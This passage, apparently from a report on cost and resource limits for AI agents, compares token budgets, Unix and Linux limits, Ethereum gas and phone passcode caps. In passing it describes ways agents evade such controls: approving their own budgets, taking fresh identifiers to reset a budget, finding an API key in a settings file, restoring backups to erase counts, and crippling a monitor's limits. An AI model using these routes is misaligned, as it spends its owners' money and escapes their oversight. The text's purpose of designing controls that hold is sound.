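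Large reservations also stop work early. Khan added the budget to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and ran 40 small tasks under a total cap of five cents. The program completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and rejected the other 18. Each completed task cost about 0.18 cents, but the program reserved roughly 1.04 cents for each. The remaining 0.96 cents was too little for another reservation, although it would probably have covered five more tasks.

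Better estimates reduce the waste. A version that learns from earlier calls lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the median almost exactly to the actual cost, but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call. That would add several minutes to the running time of a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls.

The maximum cost of a call is uncertain for reasoning models, which write out working before they answer. Providers charge for that working even when they hide it. According to Khan, the usual setting for maximum output doesn't limit the hidden part in models such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1. Suppose the meter reserves enough for a 1,000-token answer and the model also produces 9,000 tokens of reasoning. The output costs ten times the reserved amount, and the provider has already charged for the call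 by the time the meter records the overrun. Early estimates of the hidden part have been wrong by a factor of ten. Khan therefore recommends the provider's limits on reasoning as the main control for these models, with reservation as a second layer. Before relying on any reservation, an operator should check which tokens the provider's output limit covers.

Settlement is also vulnerable because the meter depends on the provider to report what each call used. If a program cancels an answer halfway through, the report may never arrive. The cautious rule is to treat the whole reservation as spent, as Khan's program does when a call fails.

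### One request, or a whole run

A limit can apply to the wrong unit even when the meter is exact. In a post about TokenOps, its open-source cost-control program, Microsoft argues that most gateways check each request against the budget of an API key, a team or a user, while the money is spent on runs. A run is one task from the first model call to the last, including everything its sub-agents do. One runaway run can use up a key's monthly limit and leave nothing for other runs. The $600 limit in the Codex case would have had this drawback even if it had worked.

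Budget caps can stop some runaway agents, since providers' hard limits now take effect within minutes. Microsoft's claim that a cap can't stop a runaway agent at all, because the total is known only afterwards, is true of a cap that waits for the monthly bill but too strong as a general claim.

TokenOps gives each run an identifier, attaches it to every call, and charges all calls with that identifier to one budget. In Microsoft's first version, a research agent and a summarising agent shared a run with a $2 cap, but they ran as separate processes and each counted its own spending from zero. Together they could spend $4 while both counts stayed within the limit. The software had passed every test despite this fault. A lock would not have helped, because the problem was having two separate counters, each of which was correct. Microsoft moved the count into a single ledger that both agents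 use.

By default, however, TokenOps checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared ledger just after each call. This saves time, but two agents that call at almost the same moment can again both find the same money available. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a trip over the network. An owner who needs a hard limit should choose this setting. The identifier also has to be out of the agent's control, or the agent could take a new one and start with a fresh budget, as with the labels in Cloudflare's gateway.

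TokenOps tries to redirect a run before stopping it. Microsoft tested this by giving a research agent search results with missing text and prices, so the agent kept searching for facts it could never find. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switched the agent to a cheaper model and told it to answer with the information it had. When the longest possible next answer would no longer fit in the remaining budget, TokenOps lowered the length limit. At the cap it stopped the run, and only an operator could resume it. Fixed rules make these decisions instead of an AI model, for the reason that Ramp's self-approving agents illustrate.

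Microsoft derived the ten rules from the parts of a bill, such as the tokens in each call, the number of repeated steps and the number of active sub-agents. It then compared them with published lists of failures, including the "unbounded consumption" entry in a list of risks for software built on language models from OWASP, a security organisation. The lists included much the same faults, among them endless loops, oversized inputs and too many sub-agents. The OWASP entry also covers people who deliberately run up a victim's bill (see the section on Bounded Autonomy).

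Microsoft reports that in 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. Microsoft was testing its own product and compared it with no control at all, so the results don't show how much a plain cap would have saved. Finishing within the cap also doesn't mean the answer was right, and a run that moves to a cheaper model and answers from incomplete results may well produce a worse one. Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't judge whether the money was well spent.

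### Limits of several sizes

A single limit can miss some failures because runs go wrong in different ways. A loop of cheap calls may take days to reach a spending limit, while one enormous call counts as only one call. Agent Contracts, by Ye and Tan, therefore sets several limits at once. Their example allows 100,000 tokens, 50 API calls, 10 rounds of work and $5 of outside costs, and ends the run when it uses up any of these. The loop would reach the call limit, and the enormous call would reach the token limit.

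The design also requires that the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents total no more than its own. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all could limit repeated steps and time, and most could limit tokens. None offered a budget in money or a rule that kept sub-agents within their parent's budget. In Khan's test with a two-cent cap, Agent Contracts, a locked counter and the Rust program all stayed within the limit, but Agent Contracts does so only if the developer remembers to run its check before every call.

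AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends limits for each pass through the agent's loop, each task and each day. Two bills of similar size show why one limit isn't enough. The accounting agent spent over $800 a minute. Ye and Tan retell the story of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up $47,000, or about $3 a minute. A rate limit of $10 a minute would have slowed the accounting agent sharply but not affected the other two. A limit of $50 a task would have stopped the accounting agent within seconds and the pair in about 17 minutes. But if a loop keeps opening new tasks that each stay under $50, only the daily limit will stop it.

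AWS recommends checking these limits before each call at a gateway outside the agent's control loop, so that a manipulated prompt can't bypass them. It also recommends slowing an agent down as the daily budget runs low. This suits a busy but healthy service, because the work continues and customers wait only a little longer. A faulty agent would keep spending, though more slowly, so AWS pairs the slowdown with a cutoff for individual runaway sessions.

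AWS also advises a review before an agent gets a more expensive tool or model, because the change can raise the financial limit even if the cap on calls stays the same. A cap of 200 calls held the accounting agent to about $670 at $3.30 a call, but with a tool that costs ten times as much, the same cap would allow about $6,700.

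## Resource limits on untrusted programs: Unix, Linux and Ethereum

Administrators of shared computers have always had to run other people's programs, some faulty and a few hostile. Unix, the older operating system on which Linux is modelled, limits each running program's memory, processor time and other resources. Linux later added control groups, which limit the combined resource use of a group of programs. Ethereum, a public network whose computers run programs for strangers, charges for every step a program takes.

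Unix, Linux and Ethereum all let the restricted party set some limit for itself. That worked badly when Ramp's coding agents approved their own budgets, but it does little harm in these systems, and the reasons can help people decide how much freedom to give an agent.

### A soft limit under a ceiling

In Unix, each process (a running program) has a soft limit and a hard limit for each resource. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the soft limit. The hard limit is the highest value the soft limit can take. This differs from a provider's hard limit, at which the provider refuses further use.

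According to the Linux man-pages entry *getrlimit(2)*, an ordinary process may set its soft limit anywhere from zero to the hard limit. It may lower its hard limit but can't raise it again. Only a process with a special privilege can raise a hard limit, and administrators can withhold that privilege from programs they don't trust.

Suppose a process starts with a soft limit of 1,000 open files and a hard limit of 4,000. It can raise the soft limit to 4,000 when it is busy and reduce it afterwards. If it then lowers the hard limit to 2,000, it can never have more than 2,000 files open, and any attempt to raise the hard limit again fails with a permission error. A careful program can lower its own hard limits before it starts a plug-in from an unknown author. The plug-in inherits those limits, and neither can undo the change. The rules for network reservations have the same asymmetry.

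The start-up code of the programming language Go raises each program's soft limit on open files to the hard limit, without needing permission. As bradfitz (2021) noted in *runtime*, a proposal to Go's developers, the service manager systemd sets the soft limit at 1,024 so as not to break certain old programs. Go programs don't have that problem. A comment in the start-up code adds that anyone who objects can set the hard limit, which Go "has no choice but to respect". Nobody needs to judge whether a Go program should have more files, because the administrator has already set the maximum.

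The soft limit on processor time works more like an alert threshold. When a process reaches it, the kernel sends a signal that ends the process by default, but the process can catch the signal and continue. The kernel then repeats the signal every second until the process reaches the hard limit, and then kills it. An owner could set a soft limit of 40 minutes and a hard limit of 45, giving an agent's program five minutes of processor time to save its work and exit.

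Some of these limits have failed without warning. According to the Linux man-pages, the limit on how much physical memory a process can occupy has had no effect since Linux 2.4.30. Older software on 32-bit machines treated some very large limits as no limit, and some older kernels did the same with a processor-time limit of zero. An administrator who relies on a limit should therefore test it with a program that tries to exceed it.

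### A full allowance for every new process

A new process inherits the limits of the process that started it, but the kernel counts most resources separately for each process. If each process may use 60 seconds of processor time, 50 processes may use 3,000 seconds in total, and memory use multiplies in the same way. The total resources used by the AI Scientist's self-launching script could therefore have grown without end even if every process stayed within its limits.

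Unix treats the number of processes differently, counting them per user. Once a user reaches the limit, the kernel blocks new ones. A program can't get around this limit by starting copies of itself, because the copies belong to the same user.

The per-user process limit has two weaknesses. The kernel doesn't apply it to processes with certain privileges or to the root account, which has full administrative powers, so an agent running as root can bypass it. The limit also covers all the processes under one user's account combined. If an agent works under its owner's account and uses 195 of 200 permitted processes, the owner can start only five more, including any needed to deal with the agent. Giving the agent a separate account solves this second problem.

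Running the agent under a separate account also protects the program that monitors it. According to the Linux man-pages, a process may change the limits of another process that runs under the same user. Without privilege, it can permanently lower the other process's hard limit but can't raise it. If the monitor shares the agent's account, the agent could cut the monitor's limit on processor time to almost nothing, and the kernel would soon kill the monitor.

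### One cap for a whole tree of processes

Control groups fix the counting problem by attaching limits to a group of processes instead of a single process. In the current version, officially described in *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the groups form a tree and every process belongs to exactly one of them. A new process starts in the same group as the process that created it, so an agent's copies stay under the agent's limits. Users rarely have to set this up themselves, because systemd automatically puts each login session, virtual machine and container in its own group (systemd, *The New Control Group Interfaces*).

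A limit on a group also covers all the groups below it. For example, if an administrator caps a parent group at 100 processes, that limit also covers group A below it, which has a cap of 500, and group B, which has no cap.

1. A has 60 processes and B has 30, so the parent's count is 90.
2. A starts ten more. A's count is 70 and the parent's is 100, and both are within their caps.
3. A tries to start another. Its own count would be 71, far below 500, but the parent's would be 101, so the kernel refuses.
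4. One of B's processes ends. The parent's count drops to 99, and A can start one more.

A's cap of 500 never has any effect, because the strictest cap on the path from a group to the top of the tree always applies. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller*, written for the previous version of control groups, which had the same rule, gives an example with a parent capped at two processes and a child with no cap. A command-line shell moves itself into the child group and tries to run a command that needs more processes than the parent's cap allows, and the kernel still refuses.

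The example also shows that a cap limits what a child can use but does not reserve that amount for it. If A had moved first, it could have taken all 100 places. Heo notes that the children's caps may add up to more than the parent's, which keeps capacity from lying idle but lets one child crowd out another. To keep 30 places free for B, an administrator can cap A at 70. The same choice arose for Khan's sub-agents, which could share one balance or have it divided in advance.

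A fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself, will probably use up the available process numbers before it reaches a memory limit. Linux therefore needs a separate limit on the number of processes.

Lowering a cap doesn't stop processes already running. If an administrator changes the cap from 100 to 50 while 80 processes are running, all 80 continue, and the kernel only prevents new ones from starting. A separate control kills every process in a group and in the groups below it, including any that start during the kill. A timer that uses this control would avoid the fault described for the AI Scientist, where stopping the first process leaves its copies running.

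Control groups also have gaps. Heo describes the memory count as "not completely water-tight", though it covers all major uses. When a process moves to another group, memory it has already used still counts toward the old group's total. By default, the count excludes memory that programs allocate in especially large blocks. The limit on processor time applies to each period, such as 50 milliseconds in every 100, not to total use. A group limited to half a processor can therefore keep using it for months unless something else ends the task.

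### Handing over a group without its limit

An administrator can hand part of the tree to someone else, or to an agent, to manage. The recipient may then create smaller groups, sort its processes among them and set limits on each. For example, an agent allowed 100 processes could limit a risky test to ten, so that a fault in the test doesn't stop the rest of its work.

The recipient must not have permission to write the files that set its own group's share. Linux stores each group's settings as files in a directory, and the file with the agent's cap of 100 is in the agent's own directory. Heo explains that this file divides up the parent's resources, so it belongs to whoever controls the parent. If the agent could write to it, the agent could change 100 to 500 and would then be limited only by any cap the administrator had set further up. An administrator can easily allow this by mistake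 by giving the agent the directory and everything in it. With a stricter setting, the kernel rejects such changes when they come from inside a suitably isolated container.

A recipient also can't escape its limits by moving its processes elsewhere. To move a process, a user needs write access to the membership list of the nearest group above both the old location and the new one. For example, a user who is given two separate groups, one capped at 100 and the other at 500, can't move processes from the first to the second, because the group above them still belongs to the administrator. Deleting a group doesn't help either, because anything left over from it remains under the limits that applied at the time.

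These rules apply the questions that Saltzer and Schroeder's inspector asked about O'Hara. The kernel checks who may change a limit and who may move a process to a different limit. Neither check depends on whether the recipient is trustworthy, so an agent can have complete freedom below its cap. The root account is again the main exception, because the checks on moving processes don't apply to it.

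### Gas, a budget that the sender chooses

Ethereum has a harder problem because it has no administrator who knows its users. Thousands of computers keep a shared ledger, and anyone can send them a transaction that runs a program. Each computer that checks the ledger has to run the program, so an endless loop would occupy all of them.

Ethereum meters computation in a unit called gas. *Breaking Bad Contracts*, an article by the security auditor Quantstamp, explains that every basic instruction has a gas cost that approximates the work it takes. The sender of a transaction sets the maximum gas it may use and pays a price per unit. The program stops if it needs more gas than that.

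Suppose a sender allows 100,000 units of gas, worth $1 at the current price. The network first checks that the sender's account holds at least $1, since the gas limit times the gas price must not exceed the balance (Beregszaszi, 2022, *EIP-4803*). If the program uses 60,000 units, the sender pays 60 cents and keeps the rest. If it needs 130,000, it stops at 100,000, the network undoes its changes to the ledger, and the sender still pays the dollar. This is reservation and settlement, with the advantage over most agents' budgets that the network can restore the ledger to its earlier state, whereas the online shop can't take back an email it has sent.

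Programs on Ethereum can call other programs, which raises the same problem as an AI system using sub-agents. The called program draws on the caller's gas, and since 2016 the caller can pass on at most 63/64 of what remains. A caller with 64,000 units left can pass on 63,000 and keeps 1,000 to deal with the result. Under the 2016 settings, a chain of nested calls therefore runs short of gas after about 340 calls. Before that, a separate rule allowed about 1,024.

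### When a self-chosen limit is safe

Three conditions make the sender's freedom to set the maximum harmless. The first is that the sender pays, so setting a very high maximum risks only their own money. Ramp's agents, by contrast, chose how much of someone else's money to spend.

Payment alone wouldn't protect the network from a rich attacker, so Ethereum also has a limit that the sender can't change. It groups transactions into blocks, and each block has a maximum total of gas. Block producers can adjust this maximum only gradually. In practice, software developers also have a good deal of influence over it. One Ethereum Improvement Proposal, a numbered document in which developers propose changes, aimed to raise the limit from 36 million to 60 million gas by changing the software's default settings.

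The third condition is that the prices match the computing resources each operation uses, and that the sender can't change those prices. Changing a gas price takes a hard fork, a rule change that the network's computers have to adopt together. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-1884* says that its own price increases require one.

Unix meets only the second condition. A process isn't charged for raising its soft limit, and the ceiling alone keeps that choice safe for others. An agent with an Ethereum account pays the network in full, but with its owner's money, so its choice of gas limit is safe for the network but not for the owner. The account's balance protects the owner. If the account holds $20 and the agent can't refill it, the agent can't spend more than $20 on gas, whatever limit it picks.

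### The 2016 attacks on underpriced operations

In September 2016 Ethereum met the first two conditions but not the third. An attacker sent transactions that repeatedly used EXTCODESIZE, an instruction that looks up the size of another program's code. It cost only 20 gas, but the network's computers had to fetch the answer from disk. *Transaction spam attack* (Buterin, 2016), published on the day of the attack, reported that checking an affected block took about 50,000 disk fetches and 20 to 60 seconds. The network produced blocks two to three times more slowly, but it never stopped, and its computers continued to agree on the contents of the ledger.

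The attacker paid for all the gas and stayed within the block limit. If each instruction caused one disk fetch, 50,000 fetches would have used a million gas, less than a quarter of what a block could then hold.

Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, first asked users to increase their cache size, which would reduce disk reads. He also asked them to vote for a block limit of 1.5 million gas, about a third of the previous level, which would cut the longest processing time by a similar factor. Developers were also working on software that would automatically halve a miner's target for the limit after any block that took more than five seconds to process. These measures were quick, but a lower block limit reduces honest use just as much as the attack.

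The attacks continued for weeks with new methods. In *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, dated 13 October, Swende (2016) was recommending a block limit of only 500,000 gas. Users were struggling to get their transactions into blocks, and computers were running short of memory because the attackers had filled the ledger with empty accounts. Swende concluded that the prices themselves had to change. A second fork would remove the empty accounts.

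Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, set out the new prices, which took effect later that month:

| Instruction | What it does | Gas before | Gas after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXTCODESIZE | Looks up the size of another program | 20 | 700 |
| BALANCE | Looks up how much money an account holds | 20 | 400 |
| SLOAD | Reads one of the program's stored values | 50 | 200 |
| CALL | Runs another program | 40 | 700 |
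| SELFDESTRUCT | Deletes the program | 0 | 5,000 |

Buterin calculated the prices from the amount of data each instruction makes a computer read, with a target of 8 megabytes per block. Instructions that load another program's code carry an extra 300 gas, so EXTCODESIZE costs more than BALANCE. The proposal also recommended a block limit of 5.5 million gas, so that the higher prices wouldn't reduce capacity for ordinary programs.

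### Why the worst price matters most

A little algebra shows how much damage one wrong price can do. Let instruction i have price p and real cost c, where the real cost might be seconds of disk time. A sender with a budget of G gas can run any mixture whose prices add up to no more than G. The sender does the most damage by spending everything on the instruction with the highest ratio of real cost to price, so the worst total is

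G × (the largest c/p on the list).

The formula doesn't depend on the average accuracy of the price list. If 99 prices out of 100 are exactly right and the last is 35 times too low, an attacker can impose 35 times the intended load. An instruction that uses resources but has a price of zero removes the bound. SELFDESTRUCT was free before the fork, although the instructions around it still used gas.

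Before the attack, the block limit was about 4.5 million gas, so a block had room for at most 225,000 uses of EXTCODESIZE at 20 gas each. With the new price and the new block limit, it had room for about 7,900. If checking time is proportional to the number of uses, those 7,900 would have taken between 3 and 10 seconds on the computers that needed 20 to 60 seconds for 50,000. The fork greatly reduced the danger but did not remove it. The formula also explains why Buterin raised a whole family of prices at once. If he had corrected only EXTCODESIZE, BALANCE would have been the obvious replacement for attackers.

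Correct prices also go out of date. The Ethereum Foundation (2021) says that finding one account takes eight or nine steps through the stored data, each of which may need several disk operations, and that Ethereum had to raise the prices of such lookups as it grew. A later upgrade raised SLOAD from 200 to 800 gas and BALANCE from 400 to 700, according to the auditing firm ChainSecurity. *EIP-2929* then argued that the increases after the 2016 attacks had been too small. It cites researchers who replayed Ethereum's history and found that the malicious transactions took 20 to 80 seconds each, compared with a few milliseconds for an average one. It proposed roughly tripling the prices of these instructions again.

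Raising the price of an operation can break legitimate programs. Before 2016, many programs calculated how much gas to pass on by subtracting 40, the old price of a call, from the gas they had left. They would have stopped working at a price of 700, so EIP-150 changed the rule to pass on as much gas as the new limit allowed. Prices also change slowly on a network with no administrator. About a month passed between the first attack and the fork, and the block limit had to contain the damage in the meantime.

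Anyone who gives an agent a budget in credits must also decide how many credits each action uses. Suppose the online shop charges its agent 40 credits for a $40 refund and one credit for an email, and the email tool accepts a list of recipients. An intruder with 100 credits could make two refunds or email every customer 100 times. The shop should charge for each recipient or cap the length of the list. Docker's budget has the same weakness because it counts models without a known price as free. As with reservation, it is safest to base each charge on the action's worst case.

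### The cap on a single transaction

Until 2025, a sender could set a transaction's gas limit as high as the limit for a whole block. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed capping every transaction at 16,777,216 (2^24) gas. The computers on the network reject any transaction with a higher gas limit, and any block that contains one. The cap does not change when the block limit does.

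Wahrstätter (2025), in *Fusaka Update*, announced that a cap on the gas a single transaction can use would take effect with an upgrade called Fusaka. At the time of the announcement, the limit for a whole block was about 45 million gas. The reasons for the cap included preventing a single transaction from disrupting the network and preparing for computers that process several transactions at once, which they can't do when one transaction fills the block. The trade publication The Defiant expected the upgrade in December 2025 (Squiffs, *Ethereum Foundation Announces Gas Limit Cap for Upcoming Fusaka Upgrade*). In January 2026, Berg proposed in *EIP-8123* a way for wallets to look up the cap "under the current fork rules".

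Few senders had to change anything. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-7825 Empirical Report* (2025) examined about 252 million transactions from six months and found that 96,564 of them, or 0.04%, would have exceeded the cap. In about a fifth of those, the sender had declared far more gas than the transaction needed. The cap applies to the declared maximum, not the gas used, so these senders only had to declare less. The others had to split their work into smaller transactions.

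The cap can leave block space unused. In the developers' discussion of *EIP-7987* (2025), which revised the cap in *EIP-7825*, one participant described a block with a limit of 45 million gas and three waiting transactions of nearly 16.8 million each. Only two fit, which leaves about a quarter of the block empty if no other transactions are waiting. The participant called this case unlikely and suggested making the block limit an exact multiple of the cap.

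The cap also doesn't reduce the total load that a determined attacker can impose. Someone who can afford to fill a block with one transaction can usually afford to fill it with three smaller ones, just as a program under a per-process limit can start more processes. The block limit and the price list are still needed to limit the total load.

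## Phone passcodes: a cap on guesses counted by a separate chip

A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, so it protects a phone only while something limits the number of guesses. A thief who has the phone can try to get around that limit by restarting the phone, taking it apart or rewriting its memory. Few budgets for AI agents have to withstand this much tampering, but an agent that manages servers can also restart programs, restore backups and install software.

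### What ten guesses are worth

An iPhone turns the passcode into an encryption key through a deliberately slow calculation that takes about 80 milliseconds. According to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*, the calculation also uses a secret number built into that phone, so a thief can't copy the data to a faster computer and guess there. At that speed, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes takes about 13 minutes, and trying all million six-digit codes takes about 22 hours. Trying every six-character password made of lowercase letters and digits would take more than five and a half years. The slow calculation is therefore enough to protect a longer password, but a short code also needs a cap on guesses.

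If all M codes are equally likely, n different guesses find the right one with probability

n/M.

Ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance against four digits and a 1 in 100,000 chance against six. Apple also makes the guesser wait between tries:

| Wrong guesses in a row | Wait before the next guess |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | None |
| 4 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 15 minutes |
| 7 | 1 hour |
| 8 | 3 hours |
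| 9 | 8 hours |
| 10 | The phone locks until someone connects it to a computer |

The waits before the tenth guess add up to 12 hours and 21 minutes. Owners can also set the phone to erase its contents after ten wrong guesses in a row, and an employer that manages the phone can choose a lower number.

Delays between guesses protect a phone much less if the total number of guesses isn't also kept low. According to Tom's Guide's *Android 17 drops lockscreen guess limits from 1,800 to 20*, Android 16 allowed 110 guesses in a day and 1,800 over five years, which is 18% of all four-digit codes. On supported phones, Google in effect replaced this rate limit with an action cap in Android 17, which allows 12 guesses in a day and 19 over five years, and locks the phone after 20 wrong ones.

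A thief's chance of guessing the code is higher than n/M, because people choose common codes and birthdays. Android Authority reports that this was Google's reason for the change. A thief tries the most likely codes first, so the first ten guesses are far more likely to succeed than the next ten, and even a strict cap can't protect someone whose code is 1234.

### The iPhone 5c: a limit in replaceable software

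On the iPhone 5c, the operating system, which ran on the phone's main processor, counted wrong guesses and imposed the delays. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) describes waits that rose from about five seconds to an hour, with the same option to erase the phone after ten failures.

In early 2016 the FBI could not unlock an iPhone 5c used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. On 16 February government lawyers asked a federal court to make Apple help, and the judge agreed the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to bypass the erase function, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, and ensure that software added no delay beyond the hardware's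 own. The court suggested that Apple supply a signed software file that would run only on this phone.

With those changes, only the 80-millisecond calculation would have slowed the FBI, which could have guessed a four-digit code in 13 minutes at most. The FBI needed Apple because the phone checked software for Apple's signature, so the limit on guesses depended on whether Apple would sign software that removed it. Apple refused, and the Justice Department dropped its demand in March after saying it had accessed the data without Apple's help.

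### Old memory, fresh guesses

Several experts had suggested another approach, copying the phone's memory and restoring the copy after each round of guesses. Skorobogatov demonstrated in September 2016 that this worked, although James Comey, then the FBI's director, had told reporters in March that it didn't. The 5c kept its count of wrong guesses in ordinary storage, so restoring the copy also restored the earlier count and allowed the same number of tries again. Skorobogatov estimated that trying every four-digit code this way would take less than two days.

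The demonstration did not change the maximum number of guesses, the counting software or the passcode check. The phone enforced the limit correctly but used an out-of-date count. A limit therefore needs a count that neither a restart nor a restored backup can lower.

An online shop could easily break this requirement by keeping its refund count in a database that it backs up every night. Suppose its agent has made 90 of 100 permitted refunds since the last backup. If the agent is allowed to restore that backup, it can erase those 90 refunds from the count. An employee who restores the backup after a crash would erase them by accident. The meter should instead take its count from a record that restoring the database doesn't change, such as the payment company's list of refunds.

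If someone restarts an iPhone during a wait between passcode guesses, the wait starts over, so restarting doesn't let them guess again sooner.

### A counter in its own chip

From the iPhone 5s onward, iPhones have had a Secure Enclave, a small processor isolated from the main one, which enforces the delays. It is meant to stay secure even if an attacker takes over the operating system. In Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the company describes how it later strengthened the storage as well. Older models used a simple memory chip that only the Enclave was wired to. Devices first released since autumn 2020 have a storage chip with "counter lockboxes", each of which holds a count, a maximum and the information needed to check a passcode. A guess works like this:

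1. The Enclave combines the entered passcode with the phone's built-in secret number and sends the result to the storage chip.
2. The storage chip adds one to the count.
3. If the count is now above the maximum, the chip erases the lockbox, and nobody can decrypt the data that depended on it.
4. Otherwise the chip checks the passcode. If it is right, the chip releases a secret needed to decrypt the data and sets the count to zero. If it is wrong, the higher count stays.

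The chip has to count a guess (step 2) before checking it (step 4). If it checked first, a thief who cut the power before it counted might get a free guess. Reservation uses the same order. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021), a survey of phone security, cites past bugs that let attackers stop the counter from increasing or reset it between guesses. It also mentions a device that the forensics company Grayshift sold in 2018, which could reportedly unlock iPhones by guessing.

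The lockbox also provides an unusually strong form of complete mediation. It holds part of what is needed to decrypt the data, so a program that skips the check can't decrypt anything. Creating a new lockbox resets the count to zero, but the new lockbox gets a new random number and therefore a different secret, which can't decrypt the old data. By contrast, a new session in Docker or a new label in Cloudflare's gateway came with both a fresh budget and full access to the models.

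Owners of AI agents can copy this arrangement by keeping the API key in the gateway that counts the calls. An agent that goes around the gateway then has no key, whereas the Codex session found one in a settings file. (Bounded Autonomy, covered later, has recovery funds that cannot be refilled, a counterpart in money to a counter that cannot be set back.)

### Who can replace the counter's software

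A separate chip prevents someone from resetting the count by restoring the phone's memory, but the chip runs software too. The day after the court order, the technology writer John Gruber (2016) asked whether Apple could also replace the software on the Secure Enclave. If so, he wrote, a similar order could remove the limits on newer phones. He added that, according to the journalist Farhad Manjoo, Apple said newer phones were not immune.

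The Enclave runs only software with a valid signature, so a thief can't install a version without the delays between guesses. Apple could still sign such a version under a court order, or someone could sign one with keys stolen from Apple. Apple has since made such a version less useful. Some of the phone's keys now depend on the exact software the Enclave is running, and the storage chip that holds the lockboxes has built-in code that nobody can change. According to Apple, altered Enclave software might remove the delays but should not be able to get more than ten guesses from the storage chip.

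Google went further with the Pixel 2 phone, whose security chip accepts new password-checking software only after someone enters the user's password. Willden (2018) explains in *Insider attack resistance* that Google requires the password because signing keys must exist somewhere, and criminals can threaten or deceive the employees who have access to them. Google can still force an update, for instance to resell a returned phone, but this wipes the secrets that decrypt the user's data. *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (2019), slides from a talk, adds that Google deliberately left out any function for backing up the chip's data, so there is no old guess count to restore.

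| Phone | What enforces the limit | After someone restores old memory | Who can replace the enforcing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 5c | The operating system | The used guesses come back | Apple |
| iPhones first released since autumn 2020 | The Secure Enclave and its storage chip | The count stays | Apple for the Enclave; nobody for the storage chip's built-in code |
| Google Pixel 2 | A separate security chip | The count stays | Google, but only with the user's password or by destroying access to the data |

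If a phone's owner has forgotten the password, this protection prevents Google from fixing a flaw in the password-checking software without destroying the phone's data. This drawback is tolerable because the software is small and rarely needs changing.

Apple made a similar choice for the servers that help users recover their stored passwords. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2016), the biggest weakness was probably that Apple could reprogram the security modules in those servers, for example to stop counting failed attempts. Apple says it has destroyed the access cards that would allow this, and that the modules delete their private key if anyone tries to alter their software. After several failures, a user has to call Apple's support staff for more attempts, but the staff can't raise the limit of ten, because the tenth failure destroys the user's record.

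The party under a limit must therefore not be able to install the software that enforces it. A company that uses a coding agent to maintain its systems can easily overlook this, because the agent may have no access to its budget but still have permission to release a new version of the gateway that checks the budget. Requiring an engineer to approve each release helps, but then the agent, or someone manipulating it, only has to persuade the engineer, who is in the same position as Willden's insiders.

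### Login attempts on a server

A website can count failed guesses on a server that the guesser has no physical access to. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, allows at most 100 consecutive failures with one login method on one account. The service must then disable that method until the user registers it again. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account. A random six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being guessed in 100 tries. The maximum is 10 for a PIN that unlocks a login device, such as a security key, and the device itself usually has to enforce it.

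A user can often ask a website to send a new one-time code. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* specifies that a new code must not reset the count of failed attempts. Otherwise a guesser could make 99 attempts, request another code and begin again.

The limit applies to each account, so it doesn't cap guesses across a whole service. Someone who makes 100 guesses at six-digit codes on each of 10,000 accounts can expect to get into one of them. The online shop's total limit multiplied in the same way when it gave each agent its own bucket.

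A server's limit also fails if someone steals the password file, because the thief can test guesses on another computer that doesn't count them. NIST therefore requires services to scramble stored passwords so that each guess takes effort to test. It also recommends scrambling them again with a secret key kept separately, preferably in protected hardware. Without that key, the stolen file is of little use for guessing, much as an iPhone's data is without the phone's built-in number.

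### A lockout also hits the owner

A guess limit applies to an owner who forgets the passcode as well as to a thief, and anyone can trigger it without knowing the passcode. Euronews (2019) reported that in April 2019 the journalist Evan Osnos found his three-year-old had locked his iPad for 25,536,442 minutes, or nearly 49 years. With the erase option on, a stranger could destroy the contents of a phone by entering wrong codes. Apple's waits between guesses offer some protection, since a child would have to keep trying for more than 12 hours to reach the tenth guess.

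Phone makers have improved the cap on guesses without weakening security. A guesser learns nothing from entering the same wrong code twice, so iPhones don't count consecutive repeats. Google made a similar change to Android in 2026 and gave the example of a "curious child". Samsung's *One UI 9.0 lockscreen security policy changes* include it too. An agent's action cap can work the same way. If a network fault makes the shop's agent send one refund request twice, and the payment service recognises the duplicate and pays only once, the second request shouldn't count towards the agent's limit of 100 refunds.

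Online accounts are easier to lock maliciously than phones, because someone who knows a username can enter 100 wrong passwords from anywhere. NIST suggests making this harder with a test for automated programs, waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, and checks on whether an attempt comes from the user's normal location or network. These measures make a lockout less likely, but the hard limit remains, so a persistent attacker may still lock the account.

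A Mac allows ten password attempts at start-up and at most 30 more through its recovery options, after which the data is permanently lost. Malicious software could destroy the data by guessing wrong on purpose, so Apple stops enforcing these limits once the user has logged in. The limits return after a restart. This gives up some protection against guessing while the user is logged in, but by then a program may already be able to read many of the files.

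An agent's budget can be abused in the same way. A stranger who sends the shop 100 convincing false complaints can use up the day's refunds, and honest customers have to wait until the owner steps in. Raising the cap to 1,000 would let the stranger take ten times as much money. A smaller limit for each customer would stop one account from using all 100 refunds, provided the stranger can't open new accounts at will.

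## Automated trading: order limits and the Knight Capital loss

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million. One of its programs kept buying and selling shares after it had filled its customers' orders. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing connected that limit to the program sending the orders. A federal rule had required such a connection since the previous year.

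### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

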